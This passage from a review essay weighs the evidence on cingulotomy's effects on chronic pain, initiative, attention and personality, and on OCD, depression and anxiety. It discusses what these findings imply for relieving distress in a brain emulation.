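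Kollenburg and colleagues cover more studies, 24 in total. They count patients as responders if their pain score or painkiller use fell by at least 30%. Where a study gave no such figures, they accept ratings such as "good" or "excellent". The rates below come from the paper's results table, because the abstract reverses the early ranges for cancer pain and other pain.

| Time since surgery | All patients | Cancer pain | Other pain |
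|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 59% (90 of 152) | 64% (63 of 99) | 51% (27 of 53) |
| Over 3 and up to 6 months | 49% (43 of 88) | 43% (15 of 35) | 53% (28 of 53) |
| 12 months or more | 77% (99 of 129) | 82% (9 of 11) | 76% (90 of 118) |

### Whether the relief lasts

Each row covers different patients from different studies, so the higher long-term figures don't show that relief grows with time. The 82% for long-term cancer pain matches the nine of 11 patients in Foltz and White's 1968 paper, and appears to rest on that paper alone. Three series seem to supply 77 of the 90 long-term responders without cancer: Foltz and White's, Wilkinson's, and one by Brown and colleagues in which 39 of 43 patients did well. In Brown's series, nine patients also had lesions in the amygdala and two in another target, so cingulotomy may not account for all of the relief.

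Following the same group over time is more informative. *Stereotactic bilateral anterior cingulotomy for intractable pain* (Yen, Kung and colleagues, 2005) reports on 22 patients, 15 of them with cancer. Hochberg and colleagues reported on 23 cancer patients. Kollenburg and colleagues tabulate counts for these two series and for those of Strauss and of Hurt and Ballantine, and the counts show no increase in relief over time.

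| Series | Cause of pain | Relief soon after surgery | Relief at later follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yen and colleagues | Cancer | 12 of 15 at 1 week | 5 of 10 at 6 months |
| Yen and colleagues | Other | 7 of 7 at 1 week | 5 of 7 at 1 year |
| Strauss and colleagues | Cancer | 13 of 13 at once | 5 of 7 at 3 months |
| Hochberg and colleagues | Cancer | 20 of 22 at once | 7 of 12 at 3 months |
| Hurt and Ballantine | Cancer | 18 of 32 by 3 months | 2 of 9 after 3 months |
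| Hurt and Ballantine | Other | 16 of 36 by 3 months | 16 of 36 after 3 months |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 people without cancer. Their median pain score fell from 8 to 3 within a month but had risen to 5 by the last follow-up, typically after about four years. So relief fades for many patients, but some of it can last for years.

The number of patients assessed also shrinks over time, which may bias the results, because many cancer patients die within months and those who survive to the next assessment may be healthier. Counting all the missing patients in Hochberg's series as failures would lower the success rate at three months from 58% to 32% (7 of 22). That would be too harsh, because a patient may die free of pain. In a series by Hassenbusch and colleagues, three of four patients had complete relief until they died two to six weeks after the operation. When a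 cancer patient's pain returns, the surgeon often cannot tell whether the effect of the lesion has worn off or a new tumour has started to hurt.

### No sham surgery

None of these series compares cingulotomy with sham surgery, in which patients go through the procedure but receive no lesion, so we can't tell how much of the improvement is a placebo response. Patients who have exhausted every other treatment may expect a great deal from something as dramatic as brain surgery. Surgeons also tend to operate when pain is at its worst, and some of that pain would ease without surgery. Cordotomy has at least been tested in a small open-label randomised trial.

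Painkiller use is also an uncertain measure of relief. McBenedict and colleagues mention that cingulate lesions ease withdrawal symptoms from addictive drugs. A patient might therefore take fewer opioids after a cingulotomy because stopping has become easier, not because the pain has lessened.

*Efficacy of intracranial surgical treatments for chronic pain* (Schmahl, Cid-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), the most recent review, covers 62 cingulotomy patients, none with cancer-related pain. The effect size from before surgery to the last follow-up was 2.6, where 0.8 counts as large. This was larger than for deep brain stimulation or lesions in the thalamus, though the reviewers advise caution because so few patients had cingulotomies. They rated every cingulotomy study in the bottom two levels of a four-level evidence scale.

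The result looks less impressive in Schmahl and colleagues' own table. The three largest series contain 49 of the 62 patients, and their average falls in pain at the last recorded point were only 21%, 35% and 40%. Five reports show a fall of more than 70%, but four of them describe just one or two patients and the fifth describes six. Surgeons are presumably more likely to publish a single case when it goes well. Schmahl and colleagues also found that every cingulotomy patient with an individual score had benefited, which is hard to believe because the operation fails in a quarter to a half of patients in most series.

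A recent case shows how hard such reports are to interpret. *Bilateral Medial Thalamotomy and Anterior Cingulotomy With Gamma Knife Radiosurgery* (Torres Monterrosa, Merlos Salazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a 45-year-old woman with a spinal cord tumour who received radiation aimed at the cingulum bundle and medial thalamus on both sides. Over a year her pain fell from 9 to 2 out of 10, and she returned to work. But she had lesions at two targets, so the cingulate lesions may have contributed little. The pain in her right arm was also gone by the second day, whereas a scan at two months still showed no lesion in the cingulum. The team suggest that radiation can change nerve cells' activity before it kills them. A placebo response could also explain the early relief.

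Her mood is relevant to whether a hub intervention would relieve more than pain. On a quality-of-life questionnaire, her self-rated anxiety and depression improved from the worst of five levels to the second best. But at 11 months, a depression inventory indicated a major depressive episode, although she denied low mood when a clinician asked her directly. Her father had died at about that time. So the case gives no clear evidence that the lesions protected her from other distress.

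### Complications

Kollenburg and colleagues counted complications in 420 patients. Thirteen (3.1%) had seizures, three (0.7%) had bleeding inside the skull and two had weakness on one side of the body. No patient died from the procedure itself. Two of Foltz and White's patients killed themselves afterwards, but both had been depressed and at risk of suicide before the operation. Sharim and Pouratian found similarly low rates of serious harm, mostly in operations without MRI guidance. Kollenburg and colleagues found no serious complications reported since 2000.

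Milder effects are more common. More than 20 patients were confused for up to a week, at least nine were temporarily incontinent, and eight became slow or hardly moved for some days. At least 29 had what their surgeons called a "change in affect", the most frequent complication in the review. Few of the surgeons defined the phrase, which could describe a patient who became emotionally flat or one who became more cheerful because the pain had eased.

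These figures are minimum estimates, because some studies mention a complication without saying how many patients had it. Changes in thinking are also easy to miss unless someone tests for them. *Palliation of intractable cancer pain by MRI-guided cingulotomy* (Wong, Gunes and colleagues) describes three patients, one of whom had cognitive impairment after the operation. Ronald Cohen's team formally tested 12 people who had cingulotomies for pain and found deficits in attention and in starting actions.

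### Why the pain bothers patients less

A common explanation is that the ACC helps make pain unpleasant, so pain feels less bad when the ACC is damaged. Researchers disagree about how the lesion does this. Kollenburg and colleagues describe a proposal by Friebel and colleagues that the ACC is overactive in people with chronic pain, and that the lesion removes the excess activity. Yen and colleagues suggest instead that the lesion interrupts fibres carrying the affective part of the pain signal. Either explanation would fit the patients' remarks and Rainville's experiment with hypnosis.

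But the pain scores in these series are poor evidence for it. A proper test would ask each patient to rate intensity and unpleasantness separately before and after the operation, as Rainville did with his volunteers, but most surgeons have used a single scale. A patient who marks 8 before a cingulotomy and 4 after it may feel weaker pain, or equally strong pain that is less unpleasant.

Another possibility is that patients pay less attention to their pain. They may become easier to distract from it and gradually get used to it. Columbia Neurosurgery's *Cingulotomy*, a hospital guide for patients, describes those who benefit as less preoccupied with their pain. The ACC belongs to the salience network, a group of brain regions that directs attention to whatever matters most. Jalon and colleagues linked relief in 12 cancer patients to weaker connections within this network.

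If cingulotomy only makes pain easier to ignore, the pain should feel as bad as ever when a doctor's question draws the patient's attention to it. If cingulotomy reduces the unpleasantness, the pain should feel less bad even then. Williams's 52-year-old lobotomy patient said, while thinking about her pain, that it did not trouble her. This favours the second explanation, but her operation damaged far more of the brain than a cingulotomy does.

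If an emulation's operators had only made its pain easier to ignore, it would suffer less while it was busy, but severe pain might still capture its attention and feel terrible. The emulation would also become worse at attending to other things that matter to it.

Apathy could also be mistaken for relief, as it probably was in some lobotomy patients. But it is unlikely to explain all the benefit of cingulotomy, because some patients became more active afterwards, which we would not expect if they had only lost their drive. Three of Strauss's patients got out of bed and walked. Of the 28 patients whose return to activity Hurt and Ballantine assessed, half resumed at least some of their usual activities.

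A different explanation is that the relief comes from cutting the cingulum bundle, which Foltz and White thought restored balance to the limbic system. They placed their lesions about 13 millimetres from the midline, farther out than most later surgeons did, which would tend to damage more white matter and less cortex. Fibres that cross the bundle may matter too. Some researchers think cingulotomy relieves depression by cutting connections with the amygdala. If cutting fibres relieves the pain, an emulation's operators might not reproduce the relief by reducing the activity of ACC neurons and leaving the tract intact. They would have to weaken particular connections instead.

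Finally, cingulotomy may change how strongly the brain suppresses incoming pain signals. Lindsay and colleagues argue that it acts on a network that includes the amygdala, part of the prefrontal cortex and the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can reduce pain signals in the spinal cord. If so, patients should report that their pain is less intense as well as less unpleasant. In at least one case, however, a man who had a cingulotomy for obsessive-compulsive disorder gave experimental pain higher ratings afterwards, and a scan showed increased blood flow near the insula. The researchers suggested that the cingulate normally inhibits that area.

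If cingulotomy relieves pain mainly by strengthening the suppression of pain signals, it works largely by reducing what reaches the brain, much as cutting a sensory pathway does. That pain relief would then give no reason to expect the same change in an emulation to relieve grief or panic as well.

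## What cingulotomy patients lose: initiative, attention and personality

Most surgeons who treated pain with cingulotomy did not formally test how their patients thought and behaved afterwards. The fullest attempt to do so was by Cohen, Kaplan, Zuffante and colleagues (1999). *Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy* compared 18 people who had had the operation at the University of Massachusetts Medical Center with 20 patients from the hospital's pain clinic who had chosen treatments other than surgery. Both groups had lasting pain from neck or back injuries, which they rated at almost 9 out of 10 before treatment. Cohen's team tested the surgical patients one to three years after their operations, when any temporary confusion should have cleared. The tests took each person about six hours.

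### Pain a year after the operation

The operated patients' average rating for the severity of their pain fell from 8.6 to 6.8 out of 10, and none of them was free of pain. Their average rating for how far pain disrupted their work, family life, recreation and emotional state fell much further, from 9.5 to 4.3. Eleven of the 18 (61.1%) said the pain bothered them less, 12 said they had benefited overall, and nobody reported getting worse. The controls rated their pain at 9.2, so the improvement was probably not just pain easing with time, though it could still include a placebo response.

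Pain severity fell by about a fifth and interference by more than half, which fits what earlier patients had told their surgeons. But the severity rating, like most surgeons' pain scales, does not separate intensity from unpleasantness, and seven of the 18 patients did not say they were less bothered.

The interference score, which measures how much pain disrupts someone's life, also depends partly on what that person wants to do. Someone who no longer cares about visiting friends will find that pain spoils fewer visits. The other tests found a loss of initiative, and that alone could improve the interference score, which improved more than any other.

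### Fewer words, designs and objects

In a standard test of verbal fluency, a person names as many animals as possible. The examiner chooses the topic and when to start, so the test does not measure unprompted speech. Cohen's team measured unprompted speech during the first clinical interview. Starting five minutes into the conversation, the examiner spent 30 minutes counting the patient's meaningful, unprompted utterances, leaving out answers to questions. An utterance had to be at least a complete phrase. Sentences that ran together counted as one utterance, and sentences more than five seconds apart counted as two.

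In two other tests, patients received an instruction but little guidance on how to carry it out. In one, they had five minutes to fill a blank sheet with as many different designs as they could. In the other, they had five minutes to build as many different objects as they could from a box of 100 pieces of Tinker Toy, a children's construction set. The objects did not have to look like anything.

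The cingulotomy patients produced significantly fewer utterances, designs and objects than the controls. But they named as many animals as the controls and did not give significantly fewer answers to open-ended questions, such as why cars are important in society. So they could still produce ideas in response to a specific question, but they produced less when they had to supply the starting point themselves.

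Their attention was weaker too, though the losses were milder. In the Stroop test, a person has to name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue, which requires holding back the habit of reading the word. The cingulotomy patients did worse at this than the controls, although they named plain colours as quickly. In a continuous performance test, which requires watching a long series of items for occasional targets, they detected as many targets as the controls but performed less consistently over time.

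The groups did not differ in intelligence, memory, language, visual perception, hand speed or performance on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In that test, a person works out a hidden rule for sorting cards and has to notice when it changes.

The losses were widespread among the patients. A statistical formula using only the utterance count and the Stroop score assigned 35 of the 38 people to the correct group. When the team classified each person using a formula calculated from the other 37 people, it got 32 right. Cohen and colleagues still call the changes subtle, and they did not measure how much the changes affected life at home or at work.

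### How far to trust the comparison

Cohen's team could not assign patients to surgery at random, and people who agree to a brain operation may differ from people who decline one. But 12 of the 18 patients had also taken the tests a week before surgery, when they did not differ significantly from the controls. Most of the controls had been referred for testing after complaining of poor concentration or similar problems, which should have made the operated patients look better by comparison.

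A second paper, *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 1999), reports tests of 12 patients, probably the same 12, before surgery and 3 and 12 months afterwards. After surgery, the patients at first had broad problems with attention and with planning and controlling their behaviour. By 12 months most of these had cleared, leaving the loss of spontaneous responses and a milder weakness in focused and sustained attention. Because each patient was compared with their own results before surgery, differences between people who accept surgery and those who refuse it cannot explain the decline. Repeated testing is also an unlikely cause, since it usually improves scores.

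The examiners knew who had had the operation. Cohen and colleagues argue that this made little difference because the scores were objective. That is convincing for a count of drawings but less so for a count of remarks in an interview, since an interviewer who talks more or leaves shorter pauses will hear fewer remarks. Patients whose pain troubles them less also have less reason to mention it. Neither explanation applies to the drawings and the toys, so those two results are better evidence of lost initiative than the interview.

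### Why earlier testing found so little

In the 1970s the psychologists Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin examined cingulotomy patients and found few lasting deficits. Most of the problems that they and others reported were mild difficulties with visual and spatial tasks that cleared within months. Corkin used a hidden-figures test, in which a person looks for a simple shape concealed in a complicated drawing. Cingulotomy impaired performance only temporarily, whereas penetrating head injuries had a lasting effect. Ochsner, Kosslyn and colleagues (2001), in *Deficits in visual cognition and attention following bilateral anterior cingulotomy*, add that in some of these studies only patients over 40 had visual and spatial deficits.

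Later studies using similar tests had mostly similar results. Yen, Kuan and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of bilateral anterior cingulotomy on neurocognitive function*, tested ten cancer patients the day before surgery, a week after it and a month after it. Six had fair to good pain relief. The only decline was in focused attention soon after the operation, while language, memory, movement, visual construction and intellect were preserved. Aetna's *Stereotactic Cingulotomy and Capsulotomy*, an American insurer's review of the evidence, describes a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder that found no significant cognitive harm two years after surgery.

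These results conflict with Cohen's less than they seem to, because his patients also kept their language, memory and intellect. The older batteries included only a few tests of each of these broad abilities and tested attention only briefly. An examiner also told patients what to do and when to begin, so a patient whose main difficulty is getting started without a prompt could do well on every test.

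More sensitive tests can detect problems that standard tests miss. In *Deficits in selective attention following bilateral anterior cingulotomy*, Janer and Pardo (1991) measured one patient's reaction times on tasks that brain scans had shown to activate the anterior cingulate. They found deficits in selective attention after the operation, but according to Ochsner and colleagues, the deficits later disappeared.

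Ochsner's team gave eight tasks to a 41-year-old woman two days before her cingulotomy and three days after it. Most tasks came in two versions. In the size task, for example, she said whether an orange was larger than a baseball, either when she saw both or when she heard their names and had to picture them. After surgery she did worse when she had to choose what to picture, or had to build or rotate a mental image. She had no new difficulty comparing the shapes of two famous faces from memory, a task that specified exactly what to picture. This resembles the pattern in Cohen's patients, who also did worse when a task left more for them to decide. But this was a single patient, tested only three days after brain surgery.

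A 2026 review, *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, still reports that testing decades after surgery found no obvious deficits, but that clinical improvement appeared to come with reduced spontaneity.

### Tension, anger and personality

Cohen, Paul and colleagues (2001), in *Emotional and Personality Changes Following Cingulotomy*, also gave mood and personality questionnaires to pain patients before and after the operation, and to pain patients who did not have it. The patients who had the operation were less tense and angry than they had been before it, and less tense and angry than the controls. They also scored lower on a personality scale for psychasthenia, an old term for a tendency to worry, doubt and obsess.

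Many people would welcome these changes, but they could result from the pain relief itself, since someone in less pain has less reason to be tense and angry. The 2001 study compared cingulotomy patients with people whose pain had continued, so it could not show that the lesion reduces tension directly. That would require a comparison with people who had gained equal relief by another route, such as a nerve block.

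Tension scores also correlated with performance on the tests of attention and initiative, and Cohen and colleagues concluded that the emotional and attentional effects are related. The correlation alone cannot show whether one effect caused the other or both depended on how much tissue the surgeon destroyed.

Cohen and colleagues recommend telling patients before surgery that they may become less spontaneous and less persistent, which may feel like a change in personality. Relatives might notice the change before the patient does. Two-thirds of the patients were glad of the operation, but a person who starts fewer conversations may not miss them, so the patients' approval does not prove that they lost little.

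Capsulotomy, which cuts fibres between the frontal lobes and deeper parts of the brain, can have stronger effects than cingulotomy. *Capsulotomy for Refractory Anxiety Disorders* cites an early series of 116 patients in which 30% had obvious signs of frontal lobe damage at follow-up. The adverse effects of capsulotomy included indifference, low initiative and poor judgment. The same paper cites a comparison in which cingulotomy caused fewer such symptoms just after surgery.

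### Recordings and tests during surgery

Cingulotomy patients can stay awake during the operation, so researchers have been able to record from single neurons in the cingulate before the surgeon destroys them. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital did this with five people having the operation for depression, bipolar disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The team called the target the dorsal anterior cingulate, though anatomists would call it midcingulate.

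The patients moved a joystick left or right for small rewards. Five dollar signs on the screen meant they had earned 15 cents and should move in the same direction again. Three dollar signs meant they had earned only 9 cents and should switch direction. On a third kind of trial, two arrowheads meant they should switch even though the reward was still 15 cents.

Of 134 neurons, 32% fired more after a reduced reward than after a standard one, and 16% fired more after the arrowheads. In one patient's session, some trials combined a larger reward with a switch in direction. On those trials 13% of the cells fired more, compared with 38% for a reduced reward, so the neurons were not simply responding to any change in the reward. On reduced-reward trials, the neurons' activity also predicted whether the patient would choose the correct direction, almost three seconds before the movement.

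Three of the five patients repeated the task within minutes of the lesion. Their error rates changed as follows.

| Trial | Errors before the lesion | Errors after the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward, same direction | 0.4% | 1% |
| Standard reward, switch direction | 3% | 28% |
| Reduced reward, switch direction | 5% | 62% |

Practice cannot explain this, because it should reduce errors. Fatigue is also unlikely, since the patients made almost no additional errors when they could carry on as before. The lesion seems to have impaired their ability to change course, especially after a loss. But there were only three patients, and the effect may have shrunk as the swelling from surgery went down. Cohen's patients, a year or more after surgery, could still switch rules when sorting cards. If some of the deficit lasts, an emulation with a weakened cingulate might persist with a course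 of action after it had stopped working.

Sheth, Mian and colleagues (2012), in *Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neurons Mediate Ongoing Behavioral Adaptation*, recorded neurons in the same region in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The patients did a task in which conflicting information slowed their responses on some trials. People usually adapt to such conflict, so it delays them less after another conflict trial than after an easy one. Neurons in the cingulate responded to both present and recent conflict. The six patients tested showed adaptation before the lesion but not after it, which Sheth and colleagues attributed to the loss of cingulate tissue.

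The study by Sheth and colleagues had no control group. In *Practice explains abolished behavioural adaptation after human dorsal anterior cingulate cortex lesions* (2015), van Steenbergen, Haasnoot and colleagues gave the same task to seven students and to six patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who watched a 23-minute documentary instead of having surgery. Adaptation fell from 38 to −41 milliseconds in the students and from 73 to 9 milliseconds in the patients. Adaptation therefore disappeared without a lesion, probably because people stop adapting once they have practised the task. Sheth and colleagues' recordings still show that the neurons respond to conflict, but their test after surgery doesn't show that people need those neurons to adapt to it.

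The most surprising result from this group of experiments is that patients moved too early more often after the lesion. Srinivasan, Asaad and colleagues (2013), in *Action Initiation in the Human Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, studied six patients, including the three who had done the reward task after their lesions. The other three had to move a joystick as soon as a white circle turned red, but not earlier. The delay varied and on some trials the signal never came, so they could not safely guess when to move. Within five minutes of the lesion, false starts became significantly more common in five of the six, even though the instructions warned against them.

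General sluggishness would not explain the false starts, because it would slow responses. These patients had trouble holding back a movement they were prepared to make, whereas Cohen's patients made fewer spontaneous remarks and drawings. Both problems could come from poorer control over when to act, but the two teams tested different people at very different times after surgery. In two of the six patients, the lesion also reached part of the supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region that helps start movements, and swelling reached it in two more.

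### Abulia and akinetic mutism

Strokes and other natural damage to the cingulate can have much more severe effects than cingulotomy, including abulia, a marked loss of the drive to start actions or speech. In its extreme form, akinetic mutism, a person is awake but hardly moves or speaks. Cohen and colleagues cite cases going back to a 1953 paper by Barris and Schuman, in which people with damage to the anterior cingulate moved little, reacted little to their surroundings and showed blunted emotions.

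These conditions may not belong on a single scale that runs from drawing slightly fewer doodles, through hardly moving for some days after a cingulotomy, to mutism. Ochsner and colleagues point out that the strokes that caused akinetic mutism had also damaged other regions, including the supplementary motor area, so a larger cingulate lesion might not be enough to cause it.

Damage deeper in the brain may also contribute to these losses. *Volume reduction in the caudate nucleus following stereotactic placement of lesions* (2000) compared scans of nine patients before and, on average, nine months after cingulotomy. The caudate nucleus, a deep structure that receives fibres from the cingulate and helps to select actions, had shrunk. Cohen's team also mention a patient who had a severe frontal lobe syndrome after strokes in both the cingulate and the caudate. An emulation's operators would therefore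 have to watch for changes far from the cingulate, even if that was the only region they altered.

Animal studies suggest that cingulate damage causes more than inertia. Macaques with cingulate lesions in both hemispheres spend less time near other monkeys, interact with them less and make fewer calls, but they handle an inanimate object more than before. This looks more like a change in what the animals find worth doing than a general loss of drive.

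### One effect or two

Cingulotomy might reduce pain patients' distress and initiative by weakening a single process that both depend on, or by damaging neighbouring tissue with two separate functions. If the functions are separate, an emulation's operators might be able to relieve its distress without reducing its initiative. If both depend on the same process, relieving the distress would also reduce initiative.

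Cohen's team expected a single effect, in which the operation would reduce pain by altering attention, intention and the production of responses. On their account, the anterior cingulate may adjust how strongly people keep responding to a signal that matters to them, including pain. A person with a damaged cingulate would then respond less to pain and to everything else. Heilbronner and Hayden (2016), in *Dorsal Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, caution that neuroscientists have no single comprehensive account of what the region does, so this theory does not establish that there is only one effect.

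A single effect could take two forms, with very different consequences for the patient's welfare. In the first, the pain feels as bad as ever, but the patient does less about it. This may have happened after some lobotomies, and it could partly explain why the number of Cohen's patients taking opiates fell from nearly all to 8 of 18. In the second, the urge to act is part of what makes pain unpleasant, so weakening the urge would make the pain less bad. Melzack and Casey's scheme might suggest this second form, because it places the urge and the unpleasantness in the same dimension.

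The first form does not fit Cohen's results well. His patients said less unprompted, but they answered direct questions normally, and the pain inventory consisted of direct questions. If they had been as troubled as before, they should have been able to say so, but 11 of 18 said they were less bothered. This argument is weaker for patients tested soon after surgery, whose problems are broader, and it fails for someone with akinetic mutism, who may not answer at all.

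The second form is harder to distinguish from two separate effects. If one process causes both changes, the patients least bothered by pain should generally also produce the fewest designs, and the two changes should fade at the same rate. Researchers could check these predictions first. A patient who regained initiative but remained untroubled by pain would be good evidence for two effects. With 18 patients, however, researchers could detect only a strong correlation, and differences in lesion size could produce a correlation even between separate effects.

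An experiment with safe but painful heat would be more informative. In one condition, the heat would stop only if the patient pressed a button. In the other, it would stop by itself unless the patient pressed the button to keep it going in return for money. A patient who had lost only initiative would press less in both conditions, and so would put up with more heat in the first but less in the second. A patient who minded the pain less would put up with more heat in both. Asking patients each time how unpleasant the heat was would provide a check. A patient might show both patterns to some degree, and testing the same person before and after surgery would help measure each.

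The researchers would also need to study pleasant experiences. If patients talked less about their grandchildren as well as their pain, and made less effort to get things they used to enjoy, the operation would have dulled more than distress. The 1999 tests measured how often patients spoke, but not whether they were complaining or joking.

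## Cingulotomy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, depression and anxiety

Surgeons have used cingulotomy on psychiatric patients for longer than on people in pain. If the lesion weakens something that pain, obsessions and depression share, it should relieve all three, and at about the same speed.

### How the operation entered psychiatry

Experiments on monkeys gave surgeons an early reason to operate on the cingulate, because stimulating it electrically altered the animals' emotional expression and suppressed activity across much of the cortex. According to *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*, Whitty and colleagues then removed the front of the cingulate gyrus in 24 patients, and four with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) improved significantly. However, *The cingulum bundle* reports that people with schizophrenia gained no lasting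 benefit, and that surgeons generally stopped offering the operation to psychotic patients.

In 1962 Foltz and White reported that their pain patients had also become less anxious or depressed. The neurosurgeon Thomas Ballantine began using cingulotomy to treat psychiatric illness at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. In the 1965 U.S. Public Health Service film *Cingulotomy for chronic neuropsychiatric illness and intractable pain*, he described the results in 61 psychiatric patients, some of whom had needed more than one operation.

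Ballantine's later series covered 198 patients. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* reports that 77 of the 120 with mood disorders (64%) recovered or improved markedly, as did 56% of those with OCD. Depression, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder responded equally well. These results would fit the idea of a common affective hub, but Ballantine rated outcomes on a subjective scale from 0 to 5, and only 32 of the patients had OCD. When later researchers applied stricter criteria to the OCD results, the success rate fell from 56% to 33%. The 64% for mood disorders is probably too high as well.

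### Obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with OCD have unwanted thoughts that keep returning, such as a fear of contamination, and feel driven to repeat acts such as washing. Researchers usually measure the severity of OCD with the Yale-Brown scale, which has ten questions and runs from 0 to 40. By convention, a patient counts as responding to treatment if the score falls by at least 35%. *From lobotomy to connectomics*, a review from April 2026, warns that a patient's life can improve a good deal without the score falling that far.

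Most of the better evidence comes from Ballantine's hospital, where three papers report on largely the same group of patients as it grew. *Cingulotomy for intractable obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Baer et al., 1995) reports on 18 people assessed before surgery and again about 27 months after it. Five (28%) responded and three partly responded.

Dougherty and colleagues (2002), in *Prospective Long-Term Follow-Up of 44 Patients Who Received Cingulotomy*, added 26 patients to those 18. The hospital operated only on patients who had tried at least three antidepressants of the type used for OCD, each for ten weeks at the highest tolerable dose, as well as additional drugs and 20 hours of behaviour therapy. Patients counted as responders if their Yale-Brown score fell by 35%, they felt moderately or much better, and they could not credit the improvement to another treatment. Five of the 44 (11%)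 met this standard about six months after their first operation. By the last follow-up, at 32 months on average, 14 (32%) met it and another six had partly responded.

*Limbic system surgery for treatment-refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Sheth, 2012) has the longest follow-up. It covers all 64 patients who had a cingulotomy for OCD at the hospital between 1989 and 2009, and defines response by the Yale-Brown score alone. At about 11 months, 35% had responded fully and 7% partly. At about five years, 47% had responded fully and 22% partly. The five-year figures reflect more than the effect of a single cingulotomy, because nearly half of the patients had had further surgery by then, in some cases a subcaudate tractotomy, which cuts white matter lower in the frontal lobe.

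Two series from Korea found similar results. In *Anterior cingulotomy for refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2003), six of 14 patients had responded after a year. Aetna describes a 2006 series by Jung and colleagues in which eight of 17 had responded after two years. The newest reviews add little. The table of cingulotomy studies in *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, published in July 2026, still relies on Ballantine's series and Sheth's.

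Few of the patients in Boston seemed to lose initiative, though the team followed most of them by telephone and may have missed subtle losses. One of Dougherty's 44 patients became apathetic and recovered within six months. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that people with OCD may lose less than pain patients because their illness has already impaired the anterior cingulate. If so, an emulation copied from a healthy person would be more likely to lose initiative, as Cohen's pain patients did, than to keep it, as most of the Boston patients seemed to.

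### A lesion elsewhere works at least as well

Capsulotomy, unlike cingulotomy, leaves the cingulate cortex in place. *Dorsal anterior cingulotomy and anterior capsulotomy for severe, refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Brown, Mikell and colleagues, 2016) compared the two operations across ten studies.

| | Cingulotomy | Capsulotomy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 81 | 112 |
| Average fall in Yale-Brown score at last follow-up | 37% | 57% |
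| Full response at last follow-up | 41% (of 51 patients) | 54% (of 50 patients) |
| Temporary adverse events | 14.3% | 56.2% |
| Serious or permanent adverse events | 5.2% | 21.4% |

These patients were not randomly assigned to cingulotomy or capsulotomy, so the groups may have differed before surgery. Still, capsulotomy does not appear less effective, which suggests that relief from OCD does not require destroying cingulate tissue.

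A supporter of the hub hypothesis could reply that capsulotomy also reduces activity in the cingulate, even though the lesion is elsewhere. There is some evidence for this. *Neuroimaging in lesioning therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, a 2026 review, lists two studies, of 35 and 37 capsulotomy patients, in which glucose use fell in the ACC. But it also fell in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and in the caudate nucleus. All three belong to a circuit that is often overactive in OCD. Either operation might work by disturbing this circuit, and the circuit could be specific to OCD.

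### Depression

The largest modern series on depression is also from Boston. Shields, Asaad and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective Assessment of Stereotactic Ablative Surgery for Intractable Major Depression*, followed 33 patients for an average of 30 months. All began with a cingulotomy, and surgeons added a subcaudate tractotomy if necessary. Eleven patients (33%) responded, 14 partly responded and eight did not. Among the 17 who had only one procedure, seven responded fully, compared with four of the 16 who had more than one. Surgeons operated again on patients for whom the first operation had failed, so this difference does not mean that a second operation makes depression worse.

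Steele and colleagues studied how the position and size of the lesions related to outcome in eight Scottish patients with major depression. According to NEJM Clinician, the patients had been ill for almost ten years on average and had each tried about 11 treatments without success. *Anterior cingulotomy for major depression* reports that the patients who had done best a year after surgery had lesions further forward. Smaller lesions also worked better, although the team had expected the opposite, and results were best at a total volume of 1 to 2 cubic centimetres.

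The best site for depression was about 9 millimetres from the midline, 19 forward and 30 up in a standard brain map. Dougherty and colleagues report that the average lesion in nine Boston patients with OCD was in almost the same place, 9 millimetres from the midline, 18 in front of a landmark called the anterior commissure and 30 above it. The two teams measured from slightly different starting points, so the match is approximate, but it suggests that a lesion at one site can help both conditions.

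It is less clear whether one lesion relieves both in the same person. Dougherty's patients rated how much their OCD, anxiety and depression had changed since surgery. Improvement in OCD correlated strongly with improvement in anxiety (0.75) and less strongly with improvement in depression (0.55), and Baer's team had found the same pattern. A common hub would produce such correlations, but there are other possible explanations. Someone who no longer spends hours a day washing has less to be anxious or depressed about, and a patient who feels better in general may overrate their improvement on all three scales. Dougherty and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which change came first.

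Sheth's longer follow-up gives the hub hypothesis less support. More than two-thirds of the patients had at least a partial response in their OCD, but their depression severity fell by only 17%. If the lesion had weakened an unpleasantness common to both conditions, depression should have improved more.

Some patients remained in despair. One of Dougherty's 44 patients died by suicide about six years after surgery, although the OCD had improved. The patient had been almost continuously suicidal for more than eight years. In Medical Xpress' *AANS* (2012), a conference report, Sheth said that two apparent suicides among 63 patients were probably what one would expect in a group with so much depression. *Neural Stimulation Successfully Treats Depression in Patients With Prior Ablative Cingulotomy* (2008) describes people who were still depressed after a cingulotomy and recovered with electrical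 stimulation of the nervous system.

### Anxiety

Anxiety can be a symptom of almost any serious illness or the main illness, as in panic disorder. Most of the evidence is about anxiety as a symptom, in Dougherty's and Baer's OCD patients and in the pain patients whom Cohen and colleagues found less tense after surgery.

Patients whose main illness was anxiety would make a better test, since relief from pain or compulsions could not explain any improvement. Kollenburg and colleagues list anxiety among the conditions for which surgeons introduced cingulotomy in 1948, but no modern series seems to report how people with panic disorder, social phobia or generalised anxiety fared after it. The closest study, *Capsulotomy for Refractory Anxiety Disorders*, followed 13 people with generalised anxiety, eight with panic disorder and five with social phobia. They had a different operation, so their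 results cannot show how losing part of the cingulate affects panic. This is a serious gap, because panic and dread are among the experiences one would most want to spare an emulation.

### Placebo, natural recovery and selection

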